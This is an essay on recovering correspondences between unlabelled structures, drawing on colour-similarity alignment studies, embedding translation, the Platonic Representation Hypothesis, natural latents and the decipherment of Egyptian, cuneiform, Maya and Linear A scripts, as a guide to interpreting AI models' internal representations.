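Take twelve hues, spaced 30 degrees apart around a colour wheel and numbered from 0 to 11. Take also twelve unknown signs, and suppose we have measured the distance between every two signs and found that they form the same kind of circle. There are $12!$, or about 479 million, ways to pair the hues with the signs. Very few of them preserve all the distances. Hue 0 can go with any of the twelve signs. Hue 1 must then go with one of that sign's two neighbours, and this choice settles the rest. If we number the signs around their circle as well, hue $k$ goes with sign

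$$f(k) = a + k \quad\text{or}\quad f(k) = a - k \pmod{12},$$

where $a$ is the sign paired with hue 0. That makes $12 \times 2 = 24$ matchings.

If we learn which sign goes with hue 0, we know $a$ but not the direction around the circle, so 2 matchings remain. Learning the sign for a second hue $k$ fixes the direction and leaves exactly 1 matching, unless $a + k$ and $a - k$ are the same sign. That happens when $2k$ is divisible by 12, which is true only of hue 0 itself and hue 6, directly opposite. Learning the sign for hue 6 therefore leaves both matchings possible.

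Suppose we now move one hue 10 degrees towards its neighbour, and the corresponding sign likewise. The circle then has a gap of 20 degrees next to one of 40, and no rotation or reflection undoes this change. Only one matching preserves the distances, and we can find it without any known pairs. An interpreter without known pairs is therefore better off with an irregular target. The irregularity must also be larger than the measurement error, or the other 23 matchings will fit almost as well.

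### Matching people's colours without labels

Real colours are lopsided in this way, and Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested in *Is my "red" your "red"?* whether people's judgements of them are lopsided enough. They asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green, to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of randomly chosen groups of 128 people and estimated a full table of distances between colours for each group.

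They then hid the names of the colours and had a computer match one group's table to another's. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between colours $i$ and $j$ for one group and $D'_{kl}$ is the distance between colours $k$ and $l$ for the other, the program looks for the matching $\Gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\, \Gamma_{jl}.$$

Here $\Gamma_{ik}$ is roughly the probability that colour $i$ for the first group corresponds to colour $k$ for the second. The sum is small when pairs that are far apart in one table go with pairs that are equally far apart in the other. The program can get stuck on a mediocre matching, so the researchers ran it from 200 starting points and kept the matching with the smallest mismatch. Only then did they check the names. These are the averages over 20 random draws of groups:

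| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in top three | Right colour in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better than the typical groups did. So colour-blind people's colours have plenty of structure, but it differs from the structure of other people's colours. In the colour-blind groups' tables, reds and greens lie close together.

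The two populations shared a good deal of structure, even though the matching between them failed. When the researchers kept the names and compared the tables of one typical and one colour-blind group, the distances had a correlation of 0.66. The program still found almost none of the right pairs. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, matching ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. A failed match therefore doesn't show that two systems have little in common, and a few known pairs might well have made this one succeed.

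The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to inferring from a successful match that people see the same colours. He recalls John Locke's puzzle about two people whose colours are systematically swapped. If my red looked to me as your green looks to you, and all my other colours were shifted to match, our judgements of similarity could still agree perfectly. Kawakita and colleagues themselves treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences.

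The group's work on language models is a good reason for the caution. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 93 colours as six-character codes and asked for the same ratings. GPT-4's table matched that of people with typical vision for 91.4% of the colours, against 11.8% for GPT-3.5. (These rates aren't comparable with the 51% above, because the human table pooled all 426 people and so had less noise.) Few people would conclude that GPT-4 sees red. It learned from text by people who do, and its answers may reflect that text. The study examined only the ratings, so GPT-4's activations might have a different structure.

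A standard formula for colour difference did much worse than GPT-4. Only 4.3% of its colours matched, even though its distances had a correlation of 0.71 with people's, not far below GPT-4's 0.77. Interpretability researchers often report correlations of this kind, but calculating them requires knowing which item goes with which, and a decipherer doesn't know that.

### Translating between embedding models

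*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this with AI models. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models may give completely different lists for the same sentence. The researchers wanted to translate an unknown model's lists into those of a known model without having both models' lists for any text.

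They took a million passages for each model, with no passage in common, and trained a network called vec2vec to translate in both directions. The training rewards it for four things:

- Its translations should be hard to distinguish from real embeddings of the receiving model.
- An embedding that goes through the shared middle layer and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's form and back should also return to where it started.
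- Distances between texts should survive translation.

These conditions all concern structure. The researchers tested the translator on batches of 8,192 new texts, checking whether the real embedding closest to each translation belonged to the right text. Across the twenty pairings of five text models, the match was correct for 82% to 100% of the texts.

Some of those pairings were easy because three of the models were built from the same underlying network and already had nearly compatible embeddings. The results for unrelated models are more impressive. For those pairs, leaving the embeddings untranslated gave the right text about 0% of the time. Optimal transport, the family of methods that Kawakita and colleagues used on colours, did no better, even though it had the same texts on both sides.

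Other results show how demanding the method is. Dropping the condition about distances reduced accuracy to zero for the one pair on which the researchers tried it. For the same pair, 50,000 embeddings from the unknown model gave 81% accuracy, but 10,000 gave only 1%. Braović and colleagues count fewer than 400 known inscriptions in Cretan hieroglyphic, too few for decipherers to use the method. Training was also unreliable with unrelated models, where only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within a fixed time, compared with 14 of 15 for related models. Someone facing a truly unknown model would have to pick out the successful runs without correct answers to check them against.

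The translations got worse as the texts became less like the training data. The translator had learned from questions and Wikipedia passages, and for unrelated models its accuracy on hospital records fell to between 1% and 60%. Translations into CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, matched the right text at most 35% of the time.

Jha and colleagues' translator could handle medical concepts such as "alveolar periostitis", which never appeared in its training data, and they see this as evidence of a universal representation. This is a real achievement, but the concept wasn't missing from the interpreter. The researchers identify the diseases in a translated record by comparing it with the known model's own embeddings of disease names. If the known model had no useful embedding for a disease, the translation would land near something else. Even with the names available, a correct name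 was among the ten closest for only 9% to 36% of records when the models were unrelated, compared with at least 76% when the same model embedded both the record and the names.

### Whether models converge on the same structure

Translation of this kind would work far more widely if all good models ended up with the same structure. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as models get more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text. They fed images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that stronger language models organised the items more like the vision models did.

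One of their measures checks whether the two models agree about which items are close together. For each of $n$ items, let $N_X(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model $X$. The score is the average overlap,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Other measures compare similarities or distances across the whole collection at once.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many of these scores rise with model size even when there is no real similarity to find. Wider models represent each item with more numbers, which produces more accidental agreement. Deeper models have more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each image was paired with the wrong text,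 measured the resulting scores, and counted only agreement above that level.

Gröger and colleagues reran the original comparison on 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 pairs of models. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common whole-collection measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how near they are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, takes their work to show that some of the reported convergence may be spurious correlation. That seems right for the whole-collection measures, but the agreement about neighbours remained after a test designed to remove such correlations.

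You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, then pointed out that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while most of the other measures are global and depend on them. To separate the two, You, Jang and colleagues linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and counted the links that two models had in common. This measure, which is global but ignores exact distances, also rose with the models' ability. When the links had to be the same length, agreement weakened at both the local and global scales. The distances therefore fail to converge, which is a problem for any method that matches by distance.

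Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. A set of only 1,024 items may contain just one other photo similar to a given beach photo, so two models can agree on that match without agreeing about much else. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compares an image model and a language model on collections of up to 15 million items. In some cases it shows, each model finds a better match in the larger collection, but the two no longer pick the same one. A concept that people lack is quite likely to depend on such fine differences, where the evidence for convergence is weakest.

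### A place for a concept nobody has

In all these experiments, both sides have the items and the problem is to pair them. Suppose instead that the interpreter has never seen one of the twelve hues. It can use two known pairs to match the other eleven. One sign will then be left over, halfway between two signs it can now read, so the interpreter will have located a concept it doesn't have.

David Hume described a case like this in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). A man has seen every shade of blue except one. If someone lays out the other shades from darkest to lightest, he will notice a larger jump where the missing shade should be. Hume thought the man could imagine the shade itself, although this broke Hume's rule that every simple idea copies an earlier experience. Hume considered the case too unusual to justify changing the rule.

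Noticing the jump is much easier than imagining the shade, because it takes only the order of the shades and a sense of how far apart they are. If the man can also imagine the shade, it is presumably because he already sees blue and lightness, so he is only filling in one more value on scales he has. Someone who cannot tell red from green has no such help, and there may be no jump anywhere among the colours they can tell apart.

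Dmitri Mendeleev did the same with chemical elements. When he arranged the known elements by atomic weight and chemical behaviour, his table had gaps, and in 1871 he published detailed predictions for three of them. The nearest known elements around one gap were silicon (28) above, tin (118) below, and zinc (65) and arsenic (75) on either side. Their atomic weights average 71.5, and Mendeleev predicted an element with a weight of about 72 and a density of 5.5. Clemens Winkler discovered the element, germanium, in 1886. Its weight is 72.6 and its density about 5.3. Mendeleev had also predicted gallium, whose discoverer first reported a density of 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that he purify his sample and measure again, and the new figure was 5.9, as predicted.

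These successes required more than finding a gap. Mendeleev could predict numerical values for the properties of missing elements because chemists had already measured those of neighbouring elements. Before Ventris had assigned sounds to any signs, he could have inferred from a gap in his grid only that a missing sign would share its consonant with one known sign and its vowel with another. A gap may also correspond to nothing. The finished Linear B grid still has no sign for "wu", and the scribes may never have used one.

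Mendeleev's table had no place for the noble gases, such as argon and neon. The whole column was missing, so there was no gap among the known elements to reveal it. When chemists announced argon in the 1890s, he at first suspected it was a form of nitrogen. Structure is good at revealing a missing value on a scale the interpreter already uses, but it can easily hide the absence of an entire scale. An interpreter of an AI model should therefore not be too reassured when every feature seems to fit between features it understands.

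### When concepts are guaranteed to translate

Experiments can show that two systems happen to share a concept. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two systems must share one. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a statistical model of the same world. Each model contains latent variables, which are quantities the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. A latent variable can represent a concept such as temperature. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent $\Lambda^A$ is a function of Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent Bob has chosen.

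The theorem makes two assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^A) = P(X_1, X_2 \mid M^B),$$

where $M^A$ and $M^B$ are their models. Each agent's latent must also explain everything that connects the two parts, so that once the latent is known, one part gives no further information about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

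Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Given both assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out:

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. Either region is enough for a good estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the molecules in one region give us practically no further information about those in the other.

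Bob's latent explains the whole connection between the two regions, so it must determine whatever they have in common. By redundancy, that includes the temperature, even if Bob has never thought of temperature and describes the gas differently. Conversely, Bob could choose the complete state of the first region as his latent, since that also accounts for any link between the regions. For Alice's concept to follow from that latent too, the first region alone must determine it. The same argument applies to the second region, and the two results together give redundancy.

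In interpretability, the target is Alice and the interpreter is Bob. If the target's concept is a natural latent and the assumptions hold, then $\Lambda^A = g(\Lambda^B)$ for some rule $g$, so the interpreter lacks at most a word for the concept. The result also tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records which side came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always agree, so the majority result is nearly redundant. By the theorem, anyone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can then recover the majority result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

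The guarantee fails in cases where an interpreter would most want it. Suppose Alice's latent is the temperature plus the position of one molecule in the first region. Her latent still explains the connection between the regions, but the second region doesn't reveal where that molecule is. If Bob has only the temperature, he can't determine her latent and lacks a distinction she has. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either observation and accounts for the whole relationship between them.

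The assumption of equal predictions may be harder to satisfy. A model that has discovered something people don't know will often predict better than they do, and the theorem doesn't apply to the part of the world where it does. People might also agree with the model's predictions but have no latent that explains them, like doctors before germ theory who could see that fevers spread through a household but had no good account of why. Translation may still succeed in such cases, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, and success would depend on which concepts the interpreter happened to have.

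Where the theorem does apply, it shows that a rule for translating exists, but not how to find it. If Bob's latent is the position and velocity of every molecule in one region, he has all the information he needs for the temperature, but he still has to work out that averaging the molecules' kinetic energy is useful. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation the rule may take, so an interpreter could have all the information that determines a concept and still be unable to apply it.

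## What known points of contact add

A few known correspondences, or anchors, can make a translation much easier to find. Ventris needed only a handful of Cretan town names to assign sounds to much of his grid, and one known pair left two ways to match the twelve hues.

Decipherers have relied on three kinds of known points of contact. A parallel text carries the same message in a known and an unknown script. Proper names sound roughly alike in most languages, so a reader who finds one can assign sounds to its signs. A known relative of the lost language supplies likely words and grammar. Archaeologists found Ugaritic, an alphabetic script, in Syria in 1929. Scholars deciphered it within about a year without a parallel text, mainly by assuming that its language was related to Hebrew. The linguist Svenja Bonmann told DW that names of places, rulers or gods can also make up for the lack of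 a parallel text. According to Ars Technica's *What happens when you put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026), every deciphered ancient language had a known point of contact, and Linear A has neither a parallel text nor a known relative.

### Royal names in Egypt and Persia

The Rosetta Stone, found in Egypt in 1799, has the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, hieroglyphic and the more cursive demotic. Anyone who knew Greek could learn roughly what the hieroglyphic text meant, but not what each sign meant. Jean-François Champollion counted 1,419 hieroglyphs against 486 Greek words, so the signs could hardly stand for one word each.

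The names were easier to find. Jean-Jacques Barthélemy had suggested in 1762 that the oval rings around some groups of hieroglyphs, now called cartouches, enclosed the names of kings or gods. The Greek text names King Ptolemy, and a second cartouche, on an obelisk from Philae, seemed to belong to Cleopatra. Champollion spelled the names p-t-o-l-m-y-s and k-l-e-o-p-a-t-r-a. The same signs for p, o and l appeared in both cartouches, in the different positions these spellings required. The signs for t differed, so he concluded that two signs could share a sound.

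Champollion's English rival Thomas Young thought that the Egyptians spelled only foreign names by sound. In September 1822 Champollion saw a much older cartouche with a sun disc, an unknown sign and two signs that he read as s. He knew Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, which Egyptian Christians wrote in an alphabet based on Greek. "Sun" in Coptic is *re*, so the name was Re-?-s-s, and Greek accounts of Egypt mention kings called Ramesses. The unknown sign also came after an ibis, the bird of the god Thoth, in what looked like the name Thutmose. On the Rosetta Stone, it was in the group of signs matching the Greek for "birthday", and the Coptic for "give birth" is *mise*.

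A parallel text, two names and a related language therefore pointed to the same reading of one sign. Champollion still got it slightly wrong, reading it as m when it stands for m and s together. In 1837 Karl Richard Lepsius pointed out that many hieroglyphs stand for two or three consonants.

In 1802 Georg Friedrich Grotefend, a German schoolteacher, was studying two short inscriptions from Persepolis, the old Persian capital, with no parallel text that he could read. They were in the simplest of the city's three unknown scripts. Persian kings of a much later period had used a fixed formula: so-and-so, great king, king of kings, son of so-and-so. Other scholars had already picked out a frequent word that probably meant "king". If the old inscriptions followed the formula, one described A as a king and the son of B, who had no royal title, and the other described C as a king and the son of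 King A.

Grotefend therefore needed a Persian king whose father hadn't been a king. Greek historians named two, Cyrus and Darius. But Cyrus's father and son were both called Cambyses, whereas B and C were different names. That left Darius, whose father was Hystaspes and whose son was Xerxes. The argument is like matching the hues, but the structure being matched is a family tree.

Grotefend found it easier to identify the names than to work out their spelling. He relied on Greek and later Persian forms of the names and got only eight of about thirty signs right. The academy in Göttingen refused to publish his paper. In 1823, an alabaster vase inscribed in both hieroglyphs and cuneiform supported his work. Champollion read the Egyptian name as Xerxes, and the cuneiform beside it included the word that Grotefend had identified as Xerxes. This was a good check because Champollion had derived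 his sound values from the names Ptolemy and Cleopatra, independently of Persian history. Henry Rawlinson, a British officer in Persia, later repeated Grotefend's achievement with two other inscriptions. He maintained that he had worked independently, but as Encyclopaedia Iranica notes, he also stated that he had consulted Grotefend's publication in Tehran in 1836.

### From Persian to Akkadian to Sumerian

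Once scholars could read Old Persian, they used it to decipher Akkadian, the language of Assyria and Babylon, which was written in the most complex script at Persepolis. In 1846 the Irish clergyman Edward Hincks looked for the Persian kings' names in the Akkadian versions and matched up the sounds. Smithsonian magazine's *The Mystery of the World’s Oldest Writing System Remained Unsolved* credits him with working out approximate values for more than 100 signs this way. He also noticed that Akkadian used a single sign for "king" where Old Persian used seven, and concluded that some Akkadian signs stood for whole words. Akkadian turned out to be a Semitic language, so scholars could use their knowledge of Hebrew to interpret words that weren't names.

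Sumerian, the older language of southern Mesopotamia, has no known relative. Its speakers had died out or switched to other languages by about 1700 BC, but Akkadian-speaking scribes went on learning it at school, much as Europeans later learned Latin. They left bilingual texts and glossaries that list Sumerian signs with their pronunciation and Akkadian equivalents. Modern students of Sumerian therefore rely on Akkadian, which scholars deciphered using Old Persian, which they had deciphered using Greek accounts of a Persian family.

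Each step in such a chain can lose something. The glossaries record Sumerian sounds in a form that suited Akkadian speakers. Modern transcriptions contain a suspicious number of words that sound the same, and some scholars think Sumerian speakers told them apart by tones or vowels that Akkadian lacked. If so, our transcriptions lack those distinctions because the scribes' language did. Meanings can be lost in the same way. The scribes usually translated *me*, the word for the divine powers and offices, with an Akkadian word for rites and offices. From this we can tell which Akkadian concept they thought was closest, but not how close it was.

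### Four translations in sealed envelopes

Many people in the 1850s doubted that anyone could read Akkadian. Hincks and Rawlinson maintained that a sign could have several readings, and one critic calculated that this allowed 393,216 ways to read the name that Hincks took to be Nebuchadnezzar. In 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot, an inventor of photography and amateur Assyriologist, proposed a test to the Royal Asiatic Society in London. He, Rawlinson, Hincks and the scholar Julius Oppert would translate the same newly copied inscription, about 800 lines on a clay prism of King Tiglath-Pileser I, without communicating. A committee would open the sealed translations and compare them.

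Talbot and Rawlinson submitted translations of the whole text. Hincks, who received his copy late, finished 28 of its 54 paragraphs, and Oppert finished 21. The judges found that the translations agreed remarkably well on the general sense and often on particular words. In all four, the king marches against a people who had withheld tribute from the god Ashur. The three who translated a list of 39 countries gave nearly all the names alike.

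The translations agreed most on names and numbers and less on ordinary words. Rawlinson translated the animals the king hunted as wild buffaloes and Hincks as wild elephants, while Talbot left the Akkadian word *amsi* untranslated. Rawlinson also wrote of 300 fugitive heretics where Hincks wrote of 300 fugitive female slaves. One would expect this pattern if the decipherment was sound but incomplete, because the Persian names had established the sounds of the signs far better than the meanings of the words.

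The translations weren't completely independent, however. One judge, H. H. Wilson, observed that the translators agreed on the country names partly because they had adopted sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had already proposed. Four people who use the same wrong sign values can agree with one another. But wrong values are less likely to produce the same connected account of wars, temples and hunts four times, so the test was still strong evidence. Researchers who compare two verbalizers should also ask whether both learned from the same training examples.

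### Landa's alphabet

A known point of contact can also be real but misunderstood. Diego de Landa, a Spanish friar and later bishop of Yucatán, wrote an account of the Maya in about 1566. He asked a Maya informant to write the signs for the letters of the Spanish alphabet and copied them. When his manuscript resurfaced in the 1860s, scholars tried to spell out Maya texts with this "alphabet" and got nonsense. Many decided the list of signs was worthless.

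Maya scribes used signs for syllables alongside signs for whole words. When Landa said the Spanish name of the letter b, which sounds like "be", his informant wrote the sign for the syllable *be*. So the pairs of signs and sounds were genuine, but Landa was wrong about what kind of sound each sign recorded.

In 1952, the Soviet scholar Yuri Knorozov proposed that the Maya wrote a word such as *kutz*, "turkey", with two syllable signs, *ku-tzu*, and left the last vowel silent. Landa's list includes a sign for *ku*. In a surviving Maya book, the word accompanying a picture of a turkey begins with that sign, so the next sign should be *tzu*. The word accompanying a picture of a dog begins with this second sign, followed by the sign Landa gave for *l*. An old Yucatec Maya word for dog is *tzul*, which fits *tzu-lu*. Landa's list has no sign for *tzu*, so Knorozov worked out its reading by combining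 the list with a picture and a related language that people still speak.

Labelled activations can mislead a researcher in the same way. A probe trained on statements labelled true and false may learn to pick out statements that most people believe, even if every label is correct.

### A dictionary of 25 words

Knorozov's first few readings led to others, and a computer can repeat this process thousands of times. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word based on the words that occur around it. If we compute word vectors separately for English and Italian, "dog" and "cane" get unrelated lists, but their relations to other words in their own languages are similar. A program can then use known translations to rotate one set of vectors until it lines up with the other.

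Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2017), in *Learning bilingual word embeddings with (almost) no bilingual data*, tested how few translations are enough. Let $X_i$ be the vector of English word $i$, let $Z_j$ be the vector of Italian word $j$, and let $D_{ij}$ be 1 if the dictionary pairs them and 0 otherwise. The program looks for the rotation or reflection $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}\,\lVert X_i W - Z_j\rVert^2.$$

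It then pairs every English word with the Italian word whose vector is now closest, recomputes $W$ using these pairs as the new dictionary, and repeats until the result stops improving.

The repetition is essential. The vectors have 300 numbers each, and a rotation in 300 dimensions has $300 \times 299/2 = 44{,}850$ adjustable angles. Even if 25 pairs matched perfectly, they would leave the other 275 dimensions free to rotate, with $275 \times 274/2 = 37{,}675$ angles undetermined. Earlier methods, which computed $W$ only once, accordingly got almost nothing right with 25 pairs. These are the percentages of test words that each method translated correctly:

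| Languages | New method, 5,000 pairs | New method, 25 pairs | New method, numerals only | Best earlier method, 25 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 39.7% | 37.3% | 39.4% | 0.07% |
| English–German | 40.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% | 0.13% |
| English–Finnish | 28.7% | 28.2% | 26.5% | 0.21% |

With 25 word pairs, the program did nearly as well as with 5,000. The rest of the information must come from the structure the two languages share, and the anchors only have to start the matching in roughly the right place. The numerals were strings such as "7" and "1992" that appear in both languages, more than 2,000 of them in each case. Collecting them takes no work, but the texts in both languages must contain them. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) reports that the numeral method failed for every language pair in its data because the training texts had been stripped of digits.

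That work was part of an effort to do without anchors altogether. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018), by Anders Søgaard and colleagues, found that such methods did much worse on languages with many word forms, such as Finnish, and when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text or different training algorithms. Using words spelled the same in both languages as anchors made the matching more reliable. *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (2018), by Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, presented a method that needs no anchors and succeeded in every case they tried. It finds its first word pairs by comparing how similar each word is to all the others in its own language, much as a hue can be identified by an irregular gap.

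So anchors aren't always necessary, but they help most when the two sets of vectors differ in structure, and training the sets separately makes their structures differ more. Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Offline Mapping*, therefore used a small dictionary during training. They kept one language's vectors fixed and trained the other's to fit them, with translated words from the surrounding text as anchors. Like vec2vec, all these methods need far more text than a lost script provides. The English vectors alone came from 2.8 billion words.

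### Describing activations by their similarity to shared examples

Anchors can also connect two neural networks without any rotation. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Luca Moschella and colleagues feed the same $K$ examples to both networks. These examples produce anchor activations $a_1,\dots,a_K$ in each network. The researchers then replace every other activation $x$ with its similarities to the anchors,

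$$r(x) = \big[\cos(x,a_1),\dots,\cos(x,a_K)\big],$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two activations.

Suppose the activation for "wolf" in one network points at 10 degrees, and the anchors "dog" and "car" point at 30 and 120 degrees. The relative representation of "wolf" consists of its cosines with the two anchors, $[\cos 20°, \cos 110°]$, or about $[0.94, -0.34]$. If a second network has the same arrangement turned by 75 degrees, all the directions change but the cosines don't. A classifier trained on one network's relative representations can therefore work on the other's without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that this succeeds across networks with different random starting points and different architectures, and even across languages, where each anchor in one language is paired with its translation in the other.

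Moschella and colleagues say that their method exploits a correspondence "when present", which is an important condition because the angles change if the second network stretches the arrangement as well as turning it. Cosines are also less informative when most activations point in similar directions, as they do in many language models. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) proposes a different measure of similarity, which first rescales the directions so that a few don't dominate. It also proposes learning the anchors instead of taking them as given.

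### A few colours for a model that has only read text

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could connect a language model's words to something outside language. They gave GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only on text, 63 colour codes with their names. Each code has three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, so (255, 0, 0) is red. The examples were the primary and secondary colours plus others from one region, such as shades of red. The model then had to name colours from the rest of the range, such as navy blue. In a similar test, they gave it small grids of zeros with a single 1 to the north or east, and it then had to name directions such as south and west.

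GPT-3 might have memorised colour codes from web pages, so the researchers also rotated the whole set of colours. Each name then went with a wrong code, but the relations among the colours stayed the same. In a third version, they paired names and codes at random, which destroyed those relations. The table shows how often one of the model's three most probable answers was right:

| | Original | Rotated | Random |
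|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Spatial words such as "left" | 64% | 65% | 21% |

Rotation made practically no difference. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical study, takes this as evidence that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space, since a memorised table of codes would be useless in the rotated version. That's a reasonable conclusion, but the scoring was generous. "Green" counted as correct for "dark green", and green was always among the examples, so a model could earn points by naming the nearest example. That would work just as well after rotation. When only the exact name counted, the model's first answer was still right for 19% of the colours, and rotation again made little difference, so copying can't fully explain the result.

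The choice of anchors mattered too. GPT-3's first answer was right 42% of the time with 70 examples spread over the whole range of colours, but 23% of the time with 63 examples concentrated in one region. Part of this difference may come from having a similarly named colour nearby. When the examples included only north, south, east and west, the model named directions such as northeast no better than chance. It could extend a pattern to new directions but didn't combine two directions unless it had seen other combinations.

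### Concepts that only one side has

An anchor pairs something the interpreter has with something the target has, so a concept that only the target has can't be an anchor. The interpreter has to reach that concept from the anchors, through its relations to them or the contexts in which it appears. For example, GPT-3 already had the words "navy blue" and "south" before it saw any examples, the Greeks and the Egyptians both had names for Ptolemy, and English and Italian speakers both know about dogs. The checkable questions that researchers use to train verbalizers are also about things that people can already describe.

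Relative representations can miss a difference between activations if the anchors don't vary along the dimension where the activations differ. Take two anchors, $a_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $a_2 = (0,1,0)$, and two activations, $x = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $y = (0.6, 0, -0.8)$. The activations point in very different directions, but both have the relative representation $[0.6, 0]$, so the interpreter can't tell them apart. In a real network, thousands of anchors would probably vary a little along every dimension, but if they hardly vary along the one that matters, noise can hide the difference. Adding more anchors of the same kind won't help much, and the interpreter may not know which examples vary along that dimension.

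Even if the anchors separate $x$ from $y$, a list of similarities only locates a concept relative to those anchors. For example, the Coptic descendant of the Egyptian word *maat* means "truth". This was a valuable anchor, but a translator with nothing else would have written "truth" everywhere and missed the word's connection to the order of the world and the king's duty to uphold it. Egyptologists learned about that connection from the passages in which *maat* occurs.

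## What the contexts of a sign reveal

Egyptologists could learn about *maat* from the passages that contain it because words with different meanings tend to occur in different contexts. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. Zellig Harris gave the classic statement in 1954, though J. R. Firth's version from 1957 is better known: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Harris defined a word's distribution as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs, and held that differences of meaning correlate with differences of distribution. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while many sentences that suit "oculist" don't suit "lawyer".

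Let $P(c \mid w)$ be the share of word $w$'s occurrences that fall in context $c$. The hypothesis is that the more alike $P(\cdot \mid w_1)$ and $P(\cdot \mid w_2)$ are, the more alike the two words are in meaning. This is only a tendency, since "hot" and "cold" have very similar contexts though they are opposites. The hypothesis also only compares words, so someone who knew neither "oculist" nor "eye-doctor" could work out from enough text that they mean the same thing and still not know what they mean.

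To get further, a reader needs some contexts she already understands. Besides words, a context can be a picture, like the tripod cauldron that confirmed Ventris's sound values, or a column of figures, or the place where an archaeologist found the object. In Linear A, the undeciphered Cretan script, the word a-sa-sa-ra-me recurs on stone offering vessels, many from mountain sanctuaries. It probably has something to do with worship, but it could be a goddess's name, a prayer or the word for an offering.

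### Sums and dates

Numbers can narrow a meaning down much more. One side of a Linear A tablet from Hagia Triada in southern Crete has a heading followed by these entries (question marks stand for signs of unknown sound):

| Word | Number |
|---|---|
| da-ri-da | 12 |
| pa-ni | 12 |
| u-?-za | 6 |
| da-si-? | 24 |
| ku-zu-ni | 5 |
| te-ke | 3 |
| da-re | 4 |
| **ku-ro** | **66** |

The first seven numbers add up to 66. On one tablet this might be a coincidence, but ku-ro comes before the sum on many others. The scribes did make mistakes. On another tablet the entries add up to 131, but the number after ku-ro is 130½. A third has ku-ro 31 on one side and ku-ro 65 on the other, followed by po-to-ku-ro 97, which looks like a grand total that is off by one.

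Scholars get the pronunciation "ku-ro" by giving Linear A signs the sounds of similar Linear B signs, and those sounds may be wrong. The sums would be just as convincing if nobody could pronounce the word, but they show only what it does in an account. The Linear B word in the same position, to-so, is Greek for "so many". A reader who had only the sums would have translated it as "total", which would fit every tablet but be the wrong meaning in Greek. Ku-ro could likewise mean "total", "all" or "so many".

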